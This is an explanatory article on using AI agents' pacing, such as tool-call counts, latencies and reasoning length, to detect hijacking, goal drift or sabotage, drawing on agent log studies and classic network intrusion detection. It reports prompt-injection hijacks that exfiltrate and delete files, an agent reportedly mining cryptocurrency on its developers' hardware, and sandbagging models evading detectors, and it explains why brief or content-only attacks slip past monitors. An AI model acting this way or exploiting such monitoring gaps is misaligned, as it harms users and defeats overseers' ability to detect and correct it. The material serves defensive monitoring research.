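# Changes in an AI agent's pacing as a warning sign of compromise or goal change

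## What is an agent's pacing, and why might a change in it matter?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files, browsing the web and sending email. Its pacing is how fast, how often and after how much deliberation it acts, as far as an observer can tell without reading what it says or does. Pacing interests security teams and AI safety researchers because a change in it might be an early sign that an outsider has redirected the agent, that the agent has taken up a goal nobody gave it, or that it is secretly sabotaging its own task. How to detect such problems in a running agent is an open question. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology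 that tests AI systems, asked the public, among other questions, what methods could detect security incidents after an agent is deployed.

### The agent loop

Agents work in a cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model combines the user's task with standing instructions and sends the text to the model. The model then either writes a final answer or issues a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. After a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the text and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer, which may take hundreds of tool calls.

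In a more compact form, which Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, use for a system that looks for anomalies in agents' tool calls, the agent is a rule $\pi$ that picks the next action:

$$a_t = \pi(h_t, G, \mathcal{T})$$

Here $h_t$ is the history of actions and tool results so far, $G$ is the goal and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of available tools. A change to the history, the goal or the rule itself can change the agent's next action and therefore its pace.

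The loop has three levels, usually called steps, requests and sessions (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026, *TraceLab*). A step is one model call plus the tool calls it produces. A request is one task from the user and usually takes several steps. A session is the whole conversation, in which each request inherits the context of the earlier ones. The agent's trace is the recorded sequence of steps, with times and counts.

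### Four measurements on one log

Here is an invented log of one request, in which a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. Reasoning tokens are the word fragments a model produces while it thinks, before it acts or answers.

| Time | Event | Since the previous event | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | User sends the task | | |
| 09:00:06 | Model calls the test runner | 6 s (model time) | 210 |
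| 09:00:10 | Test results come back | 4 s (tool time) | |
| 09:00:18 | Model calls the file editor | 8 s (model time) | 340 |
| 09:00:19 | Editor confirms the change | 1 s (tool time) | |
| 09:00:24 | Model sends its final answer | 5 s (model time) | 50 |

*Action rate* is the number of actions an agent takes per unit of time. An agent that makes two tool calls and gives an answer in 24 seconds has taken three actions, a rate of 7.5 per minute.

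*Latency* is the delay between one event and the next. The 24 seconds consist of 19 seconds of model time and 5 seconds of tool time. Human time lasts from when the answer arrives until the developer writes again.

*Tool-call frequency* is the number of tool calls for a given amount of work: two in this request, spread over three steps. (Counted per minute instead, it would be almost the same thing as action rate.)

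*Deliberation length* is the number of reasoning tokens before each action or answer, so 210, 340 and 50.

Keeping these measurements separate helps identify why an agent's pacing changed. Suppose the test suite had taken 28 seconds to run instead of 4. The request would have lasted 48 seconds and the action rate would have halved, even though the agent behaved the same way. Only the split between model time and tool time would show that the test suite caused the slowdown. The measurements also overlap. Longer deliberation increases model time, which lowers the action rate, so an observer who sees all three move together in this way should count them as one change.

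Not every log supports all four. Zhu and colleagues worked with the session logs of Codex and of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Both logs include a timestamp for every event and a token count for every model call, but only Codex's list reasoning tokens separately. Anyone relying on Claude Code's logs has to guess at deliberation from total output or model time.

Pacing appeals to defenders because they would still have all four numbers if the table's middle column contained only "user", "model" and "tool". The numbers also take little work to get, because both coding agents keep these logs by default and the analysis is mostly subtraction, whereas a monitor that reads every step needs a second language model.

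Privacy is another reason. The reasoning text in both sets of logs is encrypted, and before Zhu and colleagues published their 4,300 or so sessions they also removed the users' messages and the text going into and out of the tools. What they released still has timestamps and counts, so other people can study pace in it. Liu and colleagues make a related point about companies, which often can't obtain an agent's prompts or internal reasoning for reasons of confidentiality but can record its tool calls at a gateway, a relay between the agent and its tools. (Their own detector does read what goes into and out of each tool, so it sees a good deal more than a pacing monitor would.)

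Finally, timestamps do not depend on the agent's own account of its work. A hijacked agent can finish with a positive report about the repaired test. But Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) point out in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* that it still has to act through its tools. The software around the model logs each call, although a logged call may not look unusual.

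### Hijack, goal change and sabotage

Three conditions could cause an agent's pace to change. A hijacked agent follows an outsider's instructions, typically planted in a page, file or email that the agent reads. In a goal change, the agent pursues an end other than its assigned task without an outsider directing it. Sabotage means deliberately harming a task, or underperforming at it, while appearing to do it. CAISI's notice similarly separates attacks on a model from models that pursue misaligned objectives unprompted, which it calls "uncompromised". It has another category for backdoors, which are behaviours that somebody has deliberately hidden in a model. But a defender watching from outside has reason to use "compromise" for all three conditions, since they may look the same at first.

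**Hijack.** The simplest way a hijack changes pacing is by adding work. Suppose the test results in the log above carried planted instructions, and the agent searched a mailbox, opened three files and sent them off before returning to the repair. With five extra calls at ten seconds each, the request would take 74 seconds instead of 24 and use seven tool calls instead of two. But the action rate would fall only slightly, from 7.5 a minute to 6.5 (eight actions in 74 seconds), so a defender who watched only the rate would probably miss the hijack.

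Pace could change in other ways too. The planted task may need slower or faster tools than the real one. If it needs permissions the agent lacks, the agent may try repeatedly, and each failure adds a step. An intruder who steers the session by hand adds human pauses. If somebody substitutes another model, the model time may shift, because models write at different speeds. Zhu and colleagues measured a median of 46.8 tokens a second for Claude and 33.9 for Codex, though speeds varied widely for both.

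But a hijack need not add any calls. CAISI's *Technical Blog* on agent hijacking lists attackers' goals that vary widely in how many calls they require. The largest has the agent email out the contents of the user's five biggest files, delete the originals and the sent message, and then send a ransom note, which takes about nine calls if each deletion takes one. The smallest is a single innocuous email to an untrusted recipient, which would differ only in its address if the user had asked for an email anyway.

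*AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) gives some idea of how much the size of a hijack affects detection. It uses 12,536 synthetic traces with three types of hijack. In a full hijack, every step after the planted instruction serves the attacker. In a partial one, the agent serves the attacker for one or two steps and then returns to its task. In a delayed one, it continues normally for a while, takes a single hijacked step and then resumes its task. A simple classifier using surface features of the traces caught 88.0% of the full hijacks, 23.1% of the delayed ones and 8.2% of the partial ones. One model wrote all the traces to a script and the classifier was not a pacing detector, so the exact figures shouldn't be applied to real agents. Still, one would expect brief hijacks to be harder to catch than full ones, because an agent that strays for only a step or two leaves few surface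 signs in its trace.

Zavrak (2026) goes further, arguing in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* that attacks on tool-using agents mainly change the content of calls rather than their structure. This depends partly on which attacks are studied. In Zavrak's main dataset, the attacks change a tool's input, its output, or both, and using a substituted file path takes no more calls than using the original.

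An agent's goal can change even when nobody is attacking it. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of "goal drift" in language model agents, defines drift as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal in its instructions. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models ran a simulated hedge fund with the goal of maximising profit. They mostly kept to that goal under pressure to abandon it, but often drifted when their context contained the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. Whether such drift changes an agent's pace depends on the work. For example, a trading agent that starts buying the wrong shares can still place as many orders as before.

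An agent that takes on a second project, however, has to do extra work. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that a coding agent called ROME began unrequested activity during training, including mining cryptocurrency on its developers' hardware. A firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers. The violations recurred intermittently with no clear pattern in time, and the team at first suspected a misconfiguration or an intruder. The team traced them to ROME by matching the firewall's timestamps to the agent's tool calls, so timing revealed the source only after forbidden network traffic had raised the alarm.

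**Sabotage** here means spoiling a task, though Anthropic uses the word more broadly, for a model that turns its access inside an organisation against that organisation's systems or decisions. An agent's pace might rise or fall when it spoils a task. It could deliberate longer over how to do harm unnoticed, make extra calls to cover a change, or skip checks that an honest agent would run. It could also do the same work slightly worse without changing pace. If it put a wrong number into the file edit at 09:00:18, the log would stay identical to the second. Deliberate underperformance can also look like ordinary weakness. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), models that a red team had built to underperform imitated weaker models and so evaded detectors that relied only on behaviour. Harmless quirks in other models set off false alarms.

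### When a change of pace counts as evidence

Agents change pace for innocent reasons all the time. Tasks get harder, networks slow down, users go to lunch. Even with everything held fixed, according to *RFC AI Agent Security*, a Princeton response to CAISI's notice, the same agent given the same task frequently produces different outcomes from one run to the next. So it isn't enough that a hijack *would* slow an agent down. What matters is how much likelier the slowdown is under compromise than under ordinary causes, a quantity called the likelihood ratio:

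$$\text{odds of compromise after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{change} \mid \text{compromise})}{P(\text{change} \mid \text{ordinary causes})}$$

By this standard, a large change can be useless as evidence. If a busy server doubles every agent's model time on Monday morning, hijacked and healthy agents slow down alike, so the ratio is one and the odds don't change. A small change can be strong evidence if healthy agents almost never show it.

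Recognising a change also requires a baseline, or record of normal behaviour, which short tasks barely provide. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes runs in AgentDojo, a widely used test environment for hijacking, as only three to five calls long and too short for modelling behaviour. The researchers combined 20 to 30 tasks into sessions of about 51 calls, and their per-session detector began scoring only at the twentieth event. A hijack confined to the opening calls would be over before scoring began.

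The usual measures of a detector follow from a table of counts. Take 1,000 sessions, 50 of them compromised (again, the numbers are invented):

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all sessions that are compromised, here 5%. Recall is the share of compromised sessions that the detector flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags, here 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, here 40 of 135, or about 30%.

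The likelihood ratio of an alarm is recall divided by the false-positive rate, which is 8 here. The alarm therefore raises the odds of compromise from 1 to 19 to 8 to 19, which is the same 30%. The absence of an alarm is also informative, but only if recall is good. In this table, it lowers the chance that a session is compromised from 5% to 1.2%. If a detector catches only 8% of partial hijacks, the absence of an alarm barely changes the odds of a partial hijack.

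Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the detector, in a way that Abbasi and colleagues write out:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{base rate} \times \text{recall}}{\text{base rate} \times \text{recall} + (1 - \text{base rate}) \times \text{false-positive rate}}$$

The same detector therefore gives a larger share of false alarms as compromise gets rarer.

Recall and the false-positive rate both depend on the operator's alarm threshold, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen compromised session above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC also does not depend on the base rate, Abbasi and colleagues warn that it can hide a large number of false alarms.

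A detector can look better than it is when it is tested on the same tasks it was trained on. Zavrak's classifier, which used only tool names, response lengths and a numerical fingerprint of each call's arguments, scored 0.898 when the training and test sessions shared tasks. It scored 0.640 on new tasks, because much of what it had learned was which tools go with which task. Those features don't include timestamps, so the result doesn't show how well a pacing detector would work. But a pacing detector could easily have the same problem, since some tasks are slower than others.

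## How much does a healthy agent's pace vary?

A healthy coding agent's pace varies a great deal. One of the best public records of this variation is TraceLab, a set of logs Zhu and colleagues gathered from 43 developers' everyday use of Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. It contains 4,265 sessions, about 357,000 steps and 432,510 tool calls, from 23 models. The developers were doing ordinary research work, so nearly all of the variation below should be harmless.

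| | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | 99th percentile ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per session | 25 | 176 | 1,438 | 58 |
| Elapsed time per session | 5.1 min | 5.9 h | 206.5 h | 2,400 |
| Tool calls per request | 2 | 30 | 113 | 57 |
| Response time per request | 38 s | 6.4 min | 43.9 min | 69 |
| Tool calls per step | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Model time per step | 4.9 s | 20.2 s | 1.3 min | 16 |
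| Tool time per step | 0.1 s | 10 s | 3.2 min | 1,900 |

### What a heavy tail does to a threshold

The median session has 25 tool calls, but the mean is 101 because a few very large sessions pull it up. Simple alarms work badly on heavy-tailed distributions like this one. An alarm set at five times the median, or 125 calls, would go off in more than a tenth of ordinary sessions, since a tenth have 176 calls or more.

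The operator would have to raise the threshold to 1,438 calls to flag only one healthy session in a hundred. A hijack that adds five calls to a median session would bring the total from 25 to 30, well below that threshold.

Another common rule, flagging anything more than three standard deviations above the mean, would put the threshold above 500 calls, or twenty times the median, because the longest 1% of sessions alone push the standard deviation to at least 134 calls. Taking logarithms helps, since the TraceLab percentiles then fit a bell curve fairly well. But one standard deviation on that curve is roughly a factor of five, so about one in six sessions would have at least five times the median number of calls.

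Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, a study of 13.5 million sessions of GitHub Copilot's coding agent from one week in June 2026. The median session had 13 tool calls and the 90th percentile was 111, so an alarm set at five times the median would again go off in more than a tenth of sessions. Agents that do other work also have long tails, though shorter ones. Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, report a median of 13 model calls per session and a 99th percentile of 160 for a research agent in Microsoft 365.

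A baseline from one group may also fit another group badly. The median session lasted 5.1 minutes in TraceLab but 36 minutes in *CacheWise* (Tiwari, Peter and colleagues, 2026), which used Claude Code traces from researchers in the team's own lab. Both teams include people from the University of Washington.

### Model time, tool time and human time

Much of the spread in seconds comes from people. To see how much, one can apply the split into model, tool and human time to a whole session:

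$$T = T_{\text{model}} + T_{\text{tool}} + T_{\text{human}}$$

Across TraceLab, human time makes up 92.3% of the total, tool time 4.8% and model time 3.3%. (The shares sum to slightly more than 100%, presumably because some tools run while the model is still writing.) Most of the human time comes from sessions that developers left open for hours or days. Capping each pause at one hour lowers the human share to 64.3%.

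Action rate depends heavily on which parts of the session one counts. The average session has 101 tool calls in 8.2 hours, or about 12 an hour. Without the human time, the same calls take about 40 minutes, or roughly 150 an hour.

Other production data look similar. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) covers 35,037 coding sessions from a deployed agent. The median session was running a model or a tool for only 20% of its lifetime. In the Microsoft 365 research agent, gaps before a user's message made up 7% of the gaps between model calls but 92.6% of the idle time.

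Within a single request, little of the time is spent waiting for the human. Tools take about 60% of the time and the model about 40%. In TraceLab, calls longer than a minute make up about 4% of tool calls but 85% of tool time. In the Copilot data, the median call takes 166 milliseconds and the mean is 16.7 seconds, a hundred times longer. A session's average tool latency therefore depends mostly on whether it included a long build or test run.

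Model time can be split again:

$$T_{\text{model}} \approx T_{\text{first}} + \frac{N}{v}$$

Here $T_{\text{first}}$ is the wait before the first token, $N$ is the number of tokens the model writes, including reasoning, and $v$ is its writing speed. For Codex, Zhu and colleagues estimate a typical wait of 3.1 seconds and a median speed of 61.3 tokens a second. A median Codex step produces 184 tokens, so it should take about six seconds, about half of which is the wait before the first token.

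When the initial wait is included, the standard deviation of generation speed is more than half the mean for both agents. Codex also tends to be slower when its context, the text it processes at each step, is longer. Its median speed, also including the wait, falls from about 43 tokens a second at the shorter context lengths to about 29 near 185,000 tokens. Any method for detecting a shift has to allow for this drift, because a detector that used the opening of a long session as its baseline could easily flag it as a change in the agent.

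### Harmless causes of a shift

Task difficulty mainly changes the number of steps an agent takes. When Liu, Qiu and colleagues sorted Copilot requests by type, plain questions took a median of one model call and extended code reading took a median of nine. Tool use also varies by user and by day of the week. Agents made 20 tool calls per request for the heaviest users and 4.8 for users who mostly look things up. Sessions averaged 23 to 29 tool calls on weekdays and 28 to 34 at weekends.

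The task also affects where the time goes. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* tested Claude Code on six kinds of request and found that the model took up to 90% of the time on some and tools took up to 84% on others. Harder tasks can also add time spent waiting for a person. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

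**A new model version** changes how fast an agent writes and often how many tokens it writes. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* measured two variants of DeepSeek V4 at 51 and 21 tokens a second. Using the slower one for a research agent's writing and summarising stages raised the total running time from 10 hours to 14. An upgrade can also change token counts without changing what the agent does. With GPT-5.4, Codex's servers mostly kept the model's last output in memory for the next step, but with GPT-5.5 they mostly processed it again as new input.

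**A reasoning-effort setting** controls how much a model deliberates, so it acts on deliberation length directly and on model time through it. There is plenty for it to act on: TraceLab's Codex steps average about 170 reasoning tokens, or 41% of everything the model writes. Copilot's telemetry leaves reasoning tokens out, so a change of effort there would look like an unexplained slowdown. (Some attacks lengthen reasoning on purpose, so the setting is only one possible explanation.)

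**Automatic routing** can change the model without the user asking. In about 6.4% of Copilot sessions, either the user or Copilot switches models, mostly after errors or when a model hits its rate limit. An observer who sees only the timing could not distinguish such a switch from an intruder substituting a model, but could in most cases with a log of which model handled each call.

**Server load** lengthens the initial wait and slows writing. Servers usually process several users' requests together, producing one token for each in every round, so one request with a very long context slows all the others. In one controlled experiment in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, a short request took 8 milliseconds per token alone, 11 alongside one long-context request and 14 alongside two. Tools also slow down. When eight Codex agents shared processors instead of having their own, the same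 installation task took 66 seconds instead of 54. Copilot traffic peaks during the day at four to five times its overnight level, so some slowdowns may simply reflect the time of day.

**Caching** affects the initial wait. Servers keep the intermediate results of text they have already processed, so each step only has to process new text. After a while they discard these results, and the next step has to start over. In the Copilot data, the share of input that servers could reuse was typically 95% or more after pauses under two minutes, about 70% after pauses of two to ten minutes, and close to zero after longer pauses. Average reuse also dropped from 89% to 29% when the Microsoft 365 research agent's next call went to a different deployment of the same model in the same region. The first step after a long pause is therefore likely to be slow for reasons unrelated to the agent.

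**Context compaction** adds a long model call. When the context gets close to the model's limit, the software has the model summarise it and continues from the summary. Across 3,170 compactions, *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* measured an average delay of 156 seconds and about 5,000 tokens of output, compared with a median of 214 tokens for an ordinary TraceLab step. About a tenth of TraceLab sessions included at least one compaction. Compaction is easy to recognise because the input shrinks sharply straight afterwards.

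**Slow tools** lengthen tool time and lower the action rate. Knowing which tool the agent used is of limited help, because a single tool's run time can vary widely. In examples from Tiwari and colleagues, the same shell tool took 49 milliseconds to list a folder and tens of seconds to run a test. The difference comes from the command's text, which a pacing monitor by definition doesn't read, so it would have trouble telling a slow test from a slow upload of stolen files.

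**Retries** increase steps, tool calls, tokens and tool time. About 9% of Copilot requests involved loops of failure and retry, with a median of 36 model calls. Failures can also be slow. At the 95th percentile of duration, a failed terminal command took 48 times as long as a successful one. Retries are probably the hardest harmless cause for a defender to tell apart from compromise, because a hijacked agent that lacks permissions may retry in much the same way.

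**Parallel work** raises the action rate even if no individual agent acts faster. Only 7% of Copilot's batches of tool calls contained more than one call, but the largest contained 108. An agent may also hand part of its task to subagents, which are further copies of a model. A subagent can look like one slow tool call in the main agent's log, and Zhu and colleagues found that such calls could take minutes. Counting the subagents' own calls as well would make the session look unusually busy.

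**Human pauses and approvals** affect human time, and sometimes tool time too. In TraceLab, the median wait for a person was 1.4 minutes, but one in a hundred lasted 13.9 hours or more. Approvals are harder to see in Claude Code's logs, which give only the times of the call and the result. If a permission prompt waits an hour for an answer, the log shows an hour-long tool call. Codex also records how long most tools ran. For those calls, 18.6% of the apparent tool time fell outside the tool's own running time, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that approvals explain part of the long tail.

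People also cut runs short, sometimes because of the agent's pace. The second most common reason Anthropic lists for users interrupting Claude Code, at 17%, was that it was slow, hanging or doing too much.

### Why counts are steadier than seconds

A busy server, an empty cache and an absent user all change how long a step takes, but they don't necessarily change how many tokens the model writes or which tools it calls. This is the main reason to prefer counts to elapsed time. The difference shows in the TraceLab figures, where the 99th percentile is 58 times the median for tool calls per session and 2,400 times the median for elapsed time.

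Output tokens per step vary at least as much as model time does. Their 99th percentile is 26 times the median for Claude and 19 times for Codex, compared with 16 times for model time across both. But a change in token counts has fewer possible explanations, because one can mostly rule out the servers and the user. Task difficulty, effort settings and retries could still be the cause.

Slow tools can also raise the call counts. Codex moves long-running commands into the background, then uses another tool to wait for them or send them input, so a slow build may appear as several extra calls where Claude Code would show one long call. That waiting and input tool accounts for nearly a quarter of the Codex calls with full timings.

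Pace is even steadier when measured relative to the amount of work. Tool calls per step hardly vary in TraceLab, and Copilot's agent averages 43.6 tool calls and 40.6 model calls per session, or about one tool call per model call. But this ratio is steady because of how the agent loop works, and a hijacked agent runs the same loop, so it could make hundreds of calls for an attacker and leave the ratio almost unchanged.

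### Normal runs are getting longer

Even a good baseline goes out of date. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code runs on a request before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat from mid-January. An operator who set an alarm in September to fire on one request in a thousand would have had more false alarms by January, and could not have seen this coming by tracking the median.

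The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models fully explain it and suggests that users were also learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work. It cautions that run length is an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a faster model or parallel subagents can finish the same work sooner. The later decline came as the number of users doubled, which may have changed the mix of people and tasks.

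Long requests are much more common among heavy users than among Claude Code users overall. Among TraceLab's developers, one request in a hundred took 43.9 minutes or longer. A 45-minute limit that flagged about one in a thousand requests across all Claude Code users would therefore flag nearly one in a hundred of theirs.

Product changes can shift the baseline more abruptly. Claude Code used to ask for permission before each action by default. Newer users chose instead to auto-approve every action in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that from 14 August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans began in a mode where an automated check replaces most of the permission prompts. Users had been approving 97% of the prompts.

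This removes many pauses for user approval at once, so a pacing monitor may record longer uninterrupted runs from healthy agents. It also adds retries, because Claude usually looks for another way to do the job when the check blocks an action. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user, and the pauses return.

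## What has timing revealed about intruders in computers and networks?

Security researchers have used counts and timestamps to look for intruders since the 1980s. Much of this work goes back to *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, which the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published in 1987. She assumed that people who misuse a computer will use it abnormally, so a program could detect them from records the computer already keeps, without knowing how they got in.

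### Profiles and deviations

Each record in Denning's model lists who did what to which file or program, whether the action failed, what resources it used and when it happened. The system turns these records into profiles, each describing one kind of activity by one user or group. A profile can use an event counter (such as failed passwords per minute), an interval timer (such as the time between logins) or a resource measure (such as processor time). The counter and the timer closely resemble measures of an agent's action rate and latency.

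To decide whether a new value $x$ is a deviation, one of Denning's simplest tests compares it with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of past values:

$$|x - \mu| > d\,\sigma$$

Suppose a user logs in 10 times a day on average, with a standard deviation of 2. With a threshold of $d = 4$ standard deviations, the system flags any day with more than 18 logins or fewer than 2. At most $1/d^2$ of values, or 6.25% here, can lie that far from the mean, whatever the shape of the distribution. That guarantee fails if the user's habits drift, so Denning suggested giving recent values more weight. The guarantee can also be useless in practice when the data have a heavy tail, as the TraceLab tool-call counts do.

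Denning hypothesized that a break-in attempt would appear as a burst of failed passwords, and that someone using a stolen account would log in at unusual hours. The paper left open whether a system that looked for such anomalies could tell those caused by intruders from the rest.

### Gaps between packets

A network usually carries too much traffic to read, and much of it is encrypted. Many organisations therefore keep only flow records, which summarise each exchange between two machines with details such as its size and duration. A common timing feature is the inter-arrival time, the gap between one packet and the next. If four packets arrive at 0, 20, 40 and 1,040 milliseconds, the gaps are 20, 20 and 1,000 milliseconds.

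In *Temporal Analysis of NetFlow Datasets for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Luay, Layeghy and colleagues (2025) added data on the gaps between packets to four standard research datasets that had lacked it. Each flow now has the minimum, maximum, average and standard deviation of its gaps in each direction. Many types of attack had distinctive timing patterns. That makes sense for attacks such as packet floods, which a program sends as fast as it can. Luay and colleagues did not train a detector, so they report no hit rate.

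*Machine Learning approach to detect encrypted Cobalt Strike traffic* gives hit rates for detecting Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for testing a network's defences that real attackers also use to control infected machines. Using flow-level features of the encrypted traffic, one model caught close to 50% of the Cobalt Strike traces with a false-positive rate of 1.4%. Another caught over 84%, but with a false-positive rate of 13%. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is about 36 for the first model and 6.5 for the second, so an alarm from the first is much stronger evidence of an attack, even though that model misses about half of them. Both models combined timing with other flow features, so these results don't show how well timing would work alone.

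### Malware that calls home

Malware often contacts its operator's server on a schedule to report that the infected machine is available and to collect instructions. This is called beaconing. The schedule can help reveal the malware because it comes from a timer in the program, and a person rarely returns to a website every six hours, day and night.

The simplest test uses the gaps between successive contacts. *Network Security Modeling using NetFlow Data* (2021) computes their average and standard deviation, and treats a low standard deviation as a sign that the contacts are periodic. This test easily fails on real logs, because a sleeping laptop misses a few contacts, the network drops others, and some malware adds a random delay to each one.

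Methods built for noisy logs look for a repeating rhythm in the whole record instead. Daihes, Tzaban and colleagues (2020), in *MORTON*, describe both their own method and an earlier one, BAYWATCH. MORTON starts with a device's DNS queries, the lookups that turn a server's name into an address, and works roughly as follows:

1. It discards queries to well-known servers and to servers that many of the organisation's devices contact.
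2. It counts the remaining queries in each hour, which gives 168 numbers for a week. Delays much shorter than an hour then make little difference.
3. It measures how strongly the counts repeat at each possible frequency.
4. A neural network, trained on examples of beaconing, decides whether the resulting pattern looks like malware.

The third step uses a Fourier transform. If $x_n$ is the count in hour $n$ and $N$ is the number of hours, the strength of a rhythm with $k$ cycles per week is

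$$P_k = \left|\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\, e^{-2\pi i k n/N}\right|^2$$

Malware that calls home every six hours does so 28 times a week, and produces a peak at $k = 28$.

Some peak will appear even in random data, so BAYWATCH compares the real peak with those that appear by chance. It shuffles the time series repeatedly, say 100 times, which keeps the same activity but destroys its order, and records the highest peak each time. If the real peak is higher than nearly all of these, the rhythm is unlikely to be due to chance.

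In the original *BAYWATCH* study, Hu, Jang and colleagues (2016) applied the method to more than 30 billion web events, collected over five months from a company with over 130,000 devices. They report that it reliably exposed malicious beaconing. But the periodicity test was only part of an eight-step filter. Much of the filter served to remove legitimate beacons, because ordinary software also contacts its servers at regular intervals, for example to check for updates.

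Daihes and colleagues measured how much trouble this causes. They took DNS logs from 16,000 devices at eight companies and added synthetic beacons to 5% of the devices. They also ran the methods on a week of live traffic from two companies with 20,000 users, and looked up the flagged servers in VirusTotal, a service that combines verdicts from many security vendors. They included WARP as well, which looks for repetition in the sequence of gaps.

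| | AUROC, synthetic beacons | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | Alerts in the live week | Live alerts confirmed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORTON | 0.85 | 77% | 77 | 62% |
| BAYWATCH's periodicity test | 0.85 | 0% | 365 | about 20% |
| WARP | 0.97 | 0% | 42 | 24% |

WARP has the best AUROC in the table but detects nothing at a false-positive rate of 1%. Its lowest workable false-positive rate was 3%, and BAYWATCH's was 14.4%. At that rate, a company with 10,000 healthy devices would have about 1,440 of them flagged.

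The live results probably flatter MORTON a little. It flags devices, and Daihes and colleagues checked every server that a flagged device had contacted, whereas the other two methods flag a device together with one particular server. BAYWATCH also had to do without most of its own filters. Still, the BAYWATCH alerts are instructive. About two thirds involved traffic that really was periodic but that VirusTotal did not confirm as malicious. One was an online tool for stock traders that sent a query every two minutes. The test had found a machine's regularity, as it was designed to, and the machine was doing something harmless. (Some unconfirmed alerts may have been malware that no vendor knew about yet.)

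In *Global Analysis with Aggregation-based Beaconing Detection across Large Campus Networks*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023) saw more than 500,000 server names a day on university networks, of which over 15,000 had periodic traffic. Their system passed about ten cases a day to human analysts. Filtering for periodicity cut the list by a factor of about 33, and a ranking model cut it by a further factor of about 1,500. Besides periodicity, the model used each server's history and its connections to other machines.

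### Two connections that pause together

Intruders often hide their location by logging in to one hacked computer, called a stepping stone, and from there to another. If the connections are encrypted, an observer can't compare their contents, but a keystroke that arrives on one connection leaves on the other a moment later. Zhang and Paxson (2000), in *Detecting Stepping Stones*, built a detector based on this delay.

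They call a connection OFF once it has carried no new data for half a second, and ON again when data next appears. Two connections coincide when their OFF periods end within 80 milliseconds of each other. The basic rule flags a pair if

$$\frac{\text{number of coincidences}}{\text{OFF periods in the connection with fewer of them}} \geq 0.3$$

If one connection has 50 OFF periods, the other has 40, and 30 of them end together, the score is 30/40, or 0.75. Zhang and Paxson also required the same connection to become active first each time, as a test of causality. The coincidences had to be consecutive, with at least two if the connections meet at the same computer and four if other computers may lie between them.

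This works because people type unevenly. About a quarter of keystroke packets come at least half a second after the previous one, and 1.6% come at least ten seconds after. Two unrelated people will sometimes resume typing at the same moment, but they are very unlikely to do so repeatedly. In one test of indirect stepping stones, requiring a single coincidence produced 2,486 false positives. Requiring two in a row left 134, and requiring four left none, without missing any real pairs.

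On a day of remote-login traffic at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the timing detector, which never looks at content, found 21 of 23 stepping-stone pairs among 3,831 connections, with no false positives. The two it missed lasted 15 and 34 seconds. In five and a half hours of traffic at the University of California, Berkeley, a laborious comparison of the contents had turned up 47 pairs. The detector missed 5 of those but found 32 others, all of which proved to be real. In total, it found 74 of the 79 known pairs, or 94%. Zhang and Paxson explored the detector's settings on the university traffic, so results elsewhere will probably be somewhat worse.

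Almost none of the pairs came from intruders, though. Berkeley had more than 100 stepping stones a day, virtually all legitimate. Some people had to go through a university machine because their destination accepted connections only from that machine. One user regularly logged in from Berkeley to a site in Asia and from there back to Berkeley. Zhang and Paxson had assumed that a stepping stone would usually indicate an intruder, which they describe as "woefully optimistic". They concluded that a site would need a policy listing the stepping stones it allows.

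So almost everything the detector flagged was a real relay, but almost none of these relays were the work of intruders. The two streams were causally linked in every case, though the link wasn't evidence of bad intent.

### Why good results did not last in operation

Ten years later, Paxson and Robin Sommer generalised from this kind of experience in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They asked why anomaly detection was so popular in research when the detectors organisations ran mostly looked for known attacks.

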